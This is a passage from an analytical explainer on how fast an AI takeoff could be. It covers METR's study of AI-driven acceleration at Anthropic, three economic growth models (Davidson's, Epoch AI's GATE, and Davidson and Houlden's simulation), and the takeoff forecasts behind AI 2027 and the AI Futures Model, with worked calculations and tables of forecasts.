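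It is also becoming harder to tell whether doubling times are shrinking. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks can measure. Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours and the next doubling took four months. If every doubling took four months, the horizon would reach 128 hours after a year. If each took 0.89 times as long as the last, the ratio that r = 1.2 gives for software efficiency, it would reach 128 hours in 10.7 months. With the ratio for r = 2, it would take 8.8 months. Distinguishing these cases would require reliable tasks that take people weeks and measurements precise enough to detect a difference of a month or two.

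The horizon trend could also bend upwards for a reason unrelated to the pace of research. A system that could finish any task, however long, would have an infinite horizon. A model near that point might go from month-long tasks to year-long ones with only a small improvement in reliability.

In Epoch's data, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and each point corresponds to about 17% more compute. If compute and software efficiency together grow by a constant percentage each year, the index should rise in a straight line over time. In a takeoff, it would curve upwards. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. That gain is equivalent to nearly 12 times as much training compute. An upward curve would not be enough to show a takeoff, because a company can also raise its scores by spending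 more on training.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR tried to separate these causes in a November 2026 study. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR access to information about its training, its compute and the test results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The main result, reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, was that models had improved 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which METR widened to 1.3 to 3 to account for other sources of uncertainty.

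METR concluded that growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that percentage. By these figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it had been. This agrees well with what Anthropic said in August, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In informal Slack polls in October, by contrast, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

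METR also found that researchers mainly use Claude as an assistant and that progress doesn't yet depend on work Claude does entirely by itself, although there were signs that this might soon change. So the acceleration happened while research was only partly automated, a possibility METR had said the February risk report overlooked.

The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. The study also covers only one company, which may have gained on its rivals without the whole field speeding up.

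The first of these matters less for takeoff than for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Much of the work of improving algorithms is easy to check, so the feedback loop could accelerate on narrow capabilities alone. People outside AI companies might then see rapid progress in mathematics and programming but slow progress nearly everywhere else.

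Outsiders also can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgment more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but without that evidence, readers have to trust METR and Anthropic for the best measurement of AI's effect on AI research.

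### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic's new pace could come from a one-time improvement in tools, as at the imaginary laboratory Alder, or from progress that keeps improving the tools, as at Birch. Anthropic's compute also kept growing while METR was measuring. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the stricter question of whether progress would keep accelerating if researchers, chips and every other outside input stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

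Their answer, as an earlier section mentioned, is that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by 15%, and that it has recently raised it by about 9%. The threshold comes from the link between the index and compute. An extra point takes roughly 15 to 17% more efficient software. If r is 1, research gets harder at the same rate as software gets more efficient, so research productivity has to rise by about as much just to keep the pace constant. The 9% comes from spreading Anthropic's fourfold self-reported gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

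4^(1/16) = 1.09

This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast with AI, as the company judged in August, the gain per point was at most about 4%, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the pace. That would suggest much weaker feedback. The gain per point may also have changed recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, the gain per point over those ten would have been 15%, right at the threshold.

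The threshold also depends on how fast software efficiency and research effort grow. They assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth that counts every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which would put the 9% above it. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

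A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's coauthors describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. It lists several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but it does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore not a reliable measure of how far away a takeoff is.

The same paper suggests another method, based on company budgets instead of opinions. If a company spends its money well, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. Existing estimates imply that improving a model by one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of it. If the figure is 30%, self-sustaining acceleration would require the company to spend about half its research budget on running AI, and if it is 15%, even the whole budget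 would be barely enough. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on people and experiments. OpenAI's hundredfold increase doesn't reveal the share, which could have risen from 0.1% to 10% of research compute, or from 0.01% to 1%. The estimates behind the 15 to 30% are old, but companies could easily publish the share, and it is much harder to misjudge than one's own productivity.

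### What a takeoff would look like from outside

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a further reason not to rely on any single reading. Fast progress can come from money, chips and human effort without any compounding, while progress that has just begun to compound may look ordinary. Suppose each gain leads to 1.1 further gains of the same size after six months. The process is already past the threshold, but an extra gain would take at least three and a half years to double. Each measure can therefore miss the start of a takeoff, and each can also give a false alarm:

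| Measure | What it would show in a takeoff | What else could cause this |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research AI does alone | A rise from zero to nearly everything | AI doing extra work that nobody needed much |
| Progress multiplier | A larger value with every new model | Staff overestimating their own speed |
| Time horizon | Each doubling shorter than the last | Models getting close to handling tasks of any length |
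| Capabilities index | More points gained each year than the year before | More spending on compute, or training aimed at the tests |
| Research budget | Half or more spent on running AI | A company expecting too much from its models |

The most useful evidence would be a repeat of METR's study. If AI gave Anthropic a one-off gain, then a year later its models should still be improving about 1.9 times as fast as the old baseline, compared with about 3.6 times if the same proportional gain happened again. METR's method could distinguish these outcomes, since 3.6 lies outside its present range. A result of 2.5 would leave the question open, and it would be hard to interpret if Anthropic had greatly increased its spending on compute in the meantime.

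## How do growth models compute a takeoff?

Measurements such as METR's show how fast AI research is going now. To estimate how long a takeoff would last, a modeler also has to assume how research effort, chips and money turn into better AI, then simulate the results. Three published models do this with versions of the Jones equation. Davidson's 2023 model follows AI from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, puts the same process inside a model of the world economy. A 2025 simulation by Davidson and Thomas Houlden starts once AI does all AI research.

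### Crossing a gap in training compute

Davidson starts with the amount of computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median guess is 10³⁶ arithmetic operations using the algorithms of 2020, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run he had to compare it with. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, which the model treats as if the developer had more "effective compute":

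effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's second guess is that AI able to do only 20% of the tasks would need 10,000 times less effective compute. The evidence is thin and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. But a 10% bigger human brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and extrapolating from that gives a gap of only 10- to 100-fold. He considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

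The length of takeoff is the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. In the model, investment speeds up when AI can automate about 6% of tasks and people "wake up" to its value. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, while hardware research budgets grow by 17% a year and software research budgets by 25%. The largest training run also uses a rising share of the world's chips, up to a cap. Effective compute therefore grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years.

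That simple sum gives AI no part in the research. Davidson's full model adds this and several other things:

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, as a simple sum | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automating research and the economy | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 years |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

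The largest change, from 12 years to five, comes from automation. As AI takes over more tasks, hardware and software research speed up. World output rises too, and training budgets rise with it. A toy calculation by Davidson shows why this shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Let x be the share of tasks AI can't yet do, and suppose that people move to those tasks, so that progress is 1/x times as fast as it would be without AI. If x would otherwise fall at a steady rate of one unit of time for the whole range, going from 0.8 to zero would take 0.8 units. With AI's help, it takes:

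time = ∫ x dx from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He threw out combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many of the widest gaps, which is why allowing for uncertainty shortened the estimated takeoff. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

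The compute needed for full automation matters most, followed by the size of the gap. Cutting the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap below it. It also means that the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

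Some of the inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. In his simulation with Houlden two years later, the corresponding figure is six months. He expected faster software progress to bring full automation two to five years sooner and to shorten takeoff, so this assumption probably makes his three-year median too long.

### A planner who sees the future

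Davidson chose the investment schedule in his model. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, instead derives investment from the choices of an imaginary planner with perfect foresight. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary machinery, chips, and hardware and software research, aiming to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

Money spent on chips and research increases effective compute. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, about 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and research brings smaller gains as hardware and software approach fixed ceilings. A planner splits the compute between training AI and running it. The larger the biggest training run, the more tasks AI can do. If automating every task takes 10,000 times more training compute than at the start, each tenfold increase automates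 another quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't initially do. The compute used for running AI supplies "digital workers", who produce output alongside people, machines and land. The planner can invest part of that output in more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

With the default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, consider the default path far too aggressive to be plausible in *AI and explosive growth redux*, because world output grows 23% in 2027. They tried to slow growth by making investors unsure how much AI could automate, letting AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and preventing workers from moving to new tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40%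 of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. They worried that adding more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give the answer they wanted.

The model's prediction for AI investment is easy to check. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Potlogea and Ho give 24%, or $25 trillion, for 2025. Real investment was far lower. The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that by doing their work. Making investors uncertain and reducing their share of the gains lowered the figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the mismatch as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but they concede that investors may see problems the model leaves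 out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the planner, unlike any real investor, knows that full automation will eventually work.

Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model's results depend on its assumptions and aren't the group's forecasts. It recommends using the model to study general patterns rather than exact numbers. Some results may be errors in solving the equations. The model has over forty parameters, and an Epoch AI researcher describes its solution method as a "clunky variant of gradient descent", a procedure that improves a trial answer step by step. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

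GATE provides little independent evidence about takeoff speed. According to its technical paper, the speed of automation depends mainly on the size of the gap, a parameter borrowed from Davidson. Software progress in the model also depends on how much money goes into research, whether people or machines do the work, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho consider an intelligence explosion impossible in GATE because software improvement that rapid would require the whole economy to grow by something like 1,000% a year.

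### One pass of the software loop

The Davidson and Houlden simulation, published in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), covers exactly what GATE leaves out. It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The simulation needs four inputs:

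| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, the returns to research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the number of times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median p of 0.3 means doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. This p is low because researchers duplicate each other's work and because progress also depends on compute for experiments.

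Each pass of the loop covers one doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden count as a doubling any improvement that helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure and has supplied half of all AI progress, with compute supplying the rest. A year of overall progress is therefore worth eight software doublings, and a limit 11 years away allows 88 of them. With the median inputs, the first pass goes like this:

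1. Software doubles, from 1 to 2.
2. The clock moves forward by three months ÷ 8, or 11.4 days.
3. The length of the next doubling is 11.4 × 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 11.4 × 0.966 = 11.0 days.
4. The limits of software are now closer, so r falls by 1.2 ÷ 88, from 1.2 to 1.186.

The second pass starts from these new values, and so on. After 15 passes, in the fifth month, r drops below 1. By then a doubling takes under nine days, and each later one takes longer than the last. At the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times, equivalent to 4.4 years of overall AI progress. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one all year, software would have doubled 32 times, equivalent to four years of progress. In this median case, feedback adds only about a tenth to what the initial speed-up would have achieved alone.

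Davidson and Houlden ran the loop many times with randomly chosen inputs. They found a 57% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress would fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months were 41% and 12%. They advise rounding all of these figures to one significant figure.

The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the 57% figure. Three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress, so fitting it into one year requires software to improve at an average of six times its old pace. The simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range in which each doubling is equally likely, so 2 to 4 has the same chance as 16 to 32. About 60% of the draws are above 6. A model in which the pace jumped once and then stayed constant would therefore have given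 almost the same answer as the simulation, where runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Feedback matters more over four months. Fitting the same progress into that time requires an average of 18 times the old pace, and only 21% of the initial speed-ups are that large, yet 41% of the simulation's runs achieve it.

Changing one input at a time in the loop above, and leaving the others at their medians, shows how much each one matters:

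| Input | Progress in the first year with the low value | With the high value |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.0 years | 11 years, the limit |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| p | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The value of r matters most, because at 3.6, software reaches its limits in about eight months. The distance to those limits matters less over one year, but it determines the total progress possible. In 40% of the runs, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, so those runs can't fit ten years of progress into one year at any speed.

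### Guesses in, guesses out

Each model takes as given something that another computes:

| Quantity | Davidson (2023) | GATE | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Given, as growth rates, with budgets also rising with world output | Computed | Left out, with compute constant |
| Share of tasks AI can do | Computed from the largest training run | Computed from the largest training run and extra running time | All AI research from the start |
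| AI's effect on the pace of research | Computed from the share of tasks automated | Only through money | Given at the start, then computed |
| World output | Computed | Computed | Left out |
| Most important input for speed | Compute needed for full automation | Size of the gap | r |

The most common criticism is that the important inputs are guesses. One example is the initial speed-up in the Davidson and Houlden simulation. Their surveys of researchers suggested 10 or 28, a calculation based on other interviews gave 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden used 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements. If they had centred the same proportional range on 15, about 83% of the draws would have been above 6, instead of 60%.

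The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. They assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10²⁸ operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ that a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching people would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, which they widen to between a hundredfold and a millionfold. Then they list seven ways to learn more efficiently than a brain, such as studying only relevant material, and guess a range for each. Multiplying these ranges gives a further improvement of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. They cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

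Davidson and Houlden admit this. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, list "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations and let website visitors enter their own numbers. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model but not of the 57%, because sampling the inputs thousands of times only shows what follows from the chosen ranges and can't improve them.

Critics also object that the models leave out bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics want GATE to include slow adoption, the robots needed for physical work and the market power of AI companies. They also report that some AI researchers think the model is much too conservative because it rules out a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid extreme confidence. But the effects of these omissions may not cancel out, and GATE can't show which is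 larger.

The most serious omission from the Davidson and Houlden simulation is probably a hard limit from scarce compute. The equations set σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, at 1, which rules out any ceiling on research speed. A σ of 0.67 with equal weights would impose a fourfold ceiling, and software progress alone could then never fit more than two years of overall progress into one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would get past a tenfold improvement in algorithms, but Davidson and Houlden expect at least several tenfold improvements.

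Davidson and Houlden also tested other changes. In one version, each doubling of the pace requires training runs to take half as long, which uses up some of the software gains. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed at 57%, partly because the same rule makes the slowdown milder in simulations where progress fades. Another version starts with the AI of 2025 and lets its help with research grow over five years. This barely changed the three-year figure but raised the chance of fitting ten years into one from 17% to 32%, mainly because it starts with a higher r and more distant limits. They still consider ten years in one somewhat unlikely, but their estimate depends heavily on when the simulation begins.

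All three models also produce smooth progress because their equations allow nothing else, so none of them is evidence against a sudden jump. Davidson puts the chance of a jump of more than ten years of progress around human level at about 6%. Mostly for this reason, he added about ten percentage points to the model's probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He also generally lengthened takeoff by roughly 30%, to allow for gathering data, putting AI to use and moving people to new work. His final median is still three years, but his 80% range is 0.3 to 20 years, compared with the model's 0.8 to 12.5.

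AI took decades to get from beginner to champion in chess, Go and checkers, which is another reason to doubt a model in which it passes human ability at nearly all cognitive work within a few years. Davidson calls this an important question for further study and suggests possible answers. Investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly, AI didn't help to build them, and the ability gap among players good enough to be paid is much narrower than the gap between a beginner and a champion. The last point helps his case most, because his measure weights tasks by what people earn from them. But it doesn't show how wide the gap is for other kinds of work, which is the second most important input to his model, after the compute required for full automation.

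## How do AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model compute a takeoff?

The growth models measure the distance a takeoff has to cover in training compute or doublings of software, but it can also be measured in years of human research. A forecaster estimates how long people would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method in the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December.

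### Turning 118 years into ten months

The forecast has four milestones. It takes the date of the first as given, and it assumes no growth in training compute afterwards.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time to the next milestone with humans alone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 4 years | 5 |
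| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research at a level twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | 95 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, with a similar lead over the best professionals | | 2,000 |

Take the first step. At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human work would take 9.6 months, and at 25 it would take just under two. The forecast has the multiplier rise from 5 to 25 along the way, by the same percentage for each equal slice of the work. It therefore reaches about 11 at the halfway point. The first two years' worth of work takes 3.3 months and the second two take 1.5. In general:

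calendar time = human-only time × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) ÷ ln(M₂/M₁)

M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. For the first step, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or 0.40 years. The second step takes 0.30 years and the third only 0.16, although the third would take human researchers by far the longest. The three steps take about ten months in total and cover 118 years of human research.

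Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the calculation many times with randomly drawn human-only times, and got a median of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. But if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence stretched from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### Where the years and multipliers come from

The four-year estimate comes from several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They gave a 25% chance that it would need new training tasks that used no more compute than the old ones, and thought this would take people about two years. In the remaining 60% of cases, it would need either training that used much more compute or a new scientific idea, and they guessed about five years for each.

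The 19 years are calculated from a guess. Suppose developers have put in ten years' worth of research by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and need another five to match its best, so total effort grows by half. The gap in ability to the next milestone is twice as large. If each doubling of effort improves ability by the same factor, effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34, which takes 19 more years of research. If the first gap needed ten years instead of five, effort would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80, and the 19 years would become 60. The step would then last eleven months instead of under four.

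In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland calls these human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it's hard to know even how to ask people about them. Some came from Kokotajlo's intuitions, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

The early multipliers are a little better supported than the later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected their first estimate of 417 for the superhuman researcher and used 25, which they reached by two methods. The first starts with researchers who all work 30 times as fast, so each has a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of thought. Informal polls suggested that this shortage would cut the gain from 30 to about 7. The estimate then rises because there are 30 times as many workers, all as good as the best, and falls to 26 because they are near-copies of each other. The second method starts from a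 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies and arrives at 24. The agreement supports only part of the calculation, since both methods use the same 2.5-fold allowance for everyone being as good as the best researcher.

For the 250, they relied on their own survey of friends at AI companies. The median answer implied that replacing median judgment about experiments with the best judgment would make research 3.25 times as fast. Two jumps of that size multiply the pace by about ten. This assumes that judgment can keep improving far beyond the best humans at the same rate of return. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the gap between good and excellent researchers shows no sign of narrowing near the top, so the ceiling is probably well above the best humans. That is a reason to expect some room above human level, but it is little evidence of how much.

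The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how far the multiplier can rise. If it stopped at 25, the last two steps would take 4.6 years instead of under six months. The simulation kept the multipliers fixed, so its range, though very wide, leaves out this uncertainty. How the multiplier rises between milestones matters less. The whole takeoff would last about seven and a half months instead of ten if the multiplier rose in a straight line within each step, and 23 months if it stayed constant until each new milestone.

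Three or four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected the first of these steps to take 0.55 years and the second to take one year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected each to take 0.3 years.

Lifland says the team wrote the takeoff forecast fairly late, when changing the scenario's pace would have been a lot of work. The forecast influenced how far apart the scenario places its milestones, but otherwise it mainly explains reasoning the team had already used, so the scenario should not be read as an independent output of the forecast.

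### Can better judgment get around limited compute?

One objection to such large multipliers is Amdahl's law, since the tasks AI can't speed up would cap the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this limits how quickly a team can repeat the same steps, but not how much it learns from them. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed up that half. AI that picks experiments three times as informative would still triple what the team learns. This is a good answer, but it makes the whole forecast depend on AI becoming much better at choosing experiments.

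The other main objection is that a shortage of compute could limit progress. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives the team's reply that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But compute for experiments was growing too, so this record has the same weakness as the historical estimates of r. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI companies pay their top researchers extremely well, which suggests that talent still matters when compute is scarce, at least within the human range.

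Erdil and Barnett, the critics from the last section, think that r is near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at about 4. The pair think the usual estimates are too low because they measure how much less compute new methods need to match old results, and so miss abilities that old methods couldn't reach with any amount of compute. They suggest, for example, that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the top programs. Their point is reasonable, but they worked out the 4 backwards from their own guess of five years between a median and a top researcher, so it can't also serve as evidence for that guess.

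### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group replaced this method with a single simulation that covers both the run-up to takeoff and the takeoff itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) splits AI research into two skills. Coding includes everything involved in carrying out experiments. Research taste is the judgment that goes into choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The simulation then repeats the same cycle:

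1. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
2. Taste determines how much it learns from each. Taste that is twice as good doubles research effort.
3. Research effort accumulates and raises software efficiency, with each further gain harder to find.
4. Software efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next AI is at coding and how good its taste is.

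The fastest takeoffs come mostly from taste, because compute limits how much coding can speed up research. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour, with taste held constant, would speed up software research only about 15-fold. Taste multiplies the value of whatever experiments the company can run, so in the model it has no such limit until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers. Lifland defines m as the number of tenfold gains in research effort that come from a tenfold gain in software efficiency, by way of better taste. The other number, β, is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research that gain requires. (This β is not quite the one in the Jones equation, but m/β does the job of r.) Progress accelerates if m is greater than β:

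length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Making software ten times as efficient requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research, but it makes taste only 1.8 times as good. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would therefore take about 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, which is roughly what r = 2 gives.

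Most of this change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The modelers still used surveys for the gap between a median and a top researcher, but then looked at how fast AI had crossed the human range in other skills. This is better than directly guessing how many years it would take, though research taste might not improve at the same speed as other skills. In the interview, Lifland said that almost nobody had studied the question publicly. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how well AI designs experiments, published in October 2026, is the sort of evidence he wanted.

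Takeoff can still be fast even though progress slows down in the median case. In 38% of simulations, taste alone makes progress accelerate, and in 17% it does so at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The new model also lets compute grow instead of holding it constant, which makes the results less extreme in both directions. A takeoff that would have stalled for decades with constant compute can now reach superintelligence with additional chips.

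The new model measures takeoff from a weaker milestone, the automated coder, which can replace all of a company's human programmers but needn't be 30 times faster or more numerous. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of getting from there to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because researchers could switch to work that needs less compute. He later gave a median of two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. These figures can't be compared directly with AI 2027's median of one year, which starts from the more advanced superhuman coder. From that later milestone, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

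Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for dates. He also thinks arguments over how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about particular inputs. One such argument is over whether earlier takeoffs are faster. When the modelers kept only simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share with a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's rose from 17% to 35%, because the same settings that make AI helpful early also make it helpful later. In Davidson's model, by contrast, later takeoffs were faster. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster, because a later one would begin with far more chips already built.

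### What moved the start date

The new model also changed the forecast start of takeoff more than its forecast length. With median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 instead of January 2027. Of this roughly five-year delay, updated inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiment compute each account for about one year. The other two years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

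Part of that last change corrected a mistake. The old model assumed that software would keep improving twice as fast for as long as AI doubled the speed of research, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The mistake affected the date but not the takeoff forecast, which already expressed the difficulty of each step in human years. A bug in how the old model estimated AI's help between the present and the superhuman coder also contributed.

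The choice of curve matters much more for the date than it did for the takeoff. In the old model's curve for METR's time horizons, each doubling took 0.9 times as long as the last, a value Lifland says it used simply because it seemed reasonable. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so it reaches whatever length a superhuman coder needs before then. With 0.95 the horizon takes 80 months to become infinite, and with 1 it never does. Early data would barely distinguish these cases.

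The blogger titotal criticised the forecast on several such points. Lifland accepted some of them and changed the model, but rejected the suggestion that such forecasting has little value. He thinks intuition will keep determining the result until forecasters find a trend that most of them agree how to extend. The new model at least shows how much the forecast depends on inputs such as the shape of the curve, because it lets them vary. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, changing from an accelerating curve to an exponential one moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Using the more recent four-month doubling time then brought it back to 2030.

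### The forecasts through 2026

The group then revised its dates several times, mostly towards earlier ones.

| Forecast made | When: Kokotajlo's median | When: Lifland's median | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | About a year to superintelligence |
| Winter 2025–26 (automated coder) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Lifland: 30% within one year, 60% within three |
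| April 2026 (automated coder) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Dates for later milestones moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 (automated coder) | November 2027 | January 2030 | Very fast takeoffs less likely |
| November 2026 (superhuman AI researcher) | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can do all white-collar work |

Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median takeoff time. In the interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland's median dates were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but his median time between them was only 1.25 years. Both dates have long tails of late outcomes, which widen the gap between the medians.

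In April, Kokotajlo cut the task length he thinks an automated coder must be able to handle from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that relies less on time horizons. It assumes that the speed-up AI gives programmers, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

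The weak point is the starting value for the speed-up from AI. METR's trial found a speed-up between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x. Starting from 1.2x would give a date of May 2029, and starting from 4x would give September 2027. The August update also added a delay to the model, so that a new AI must be trained before it can benefit from better software. The earlier version lacked this delay and produced very fast takeoffs too easily.

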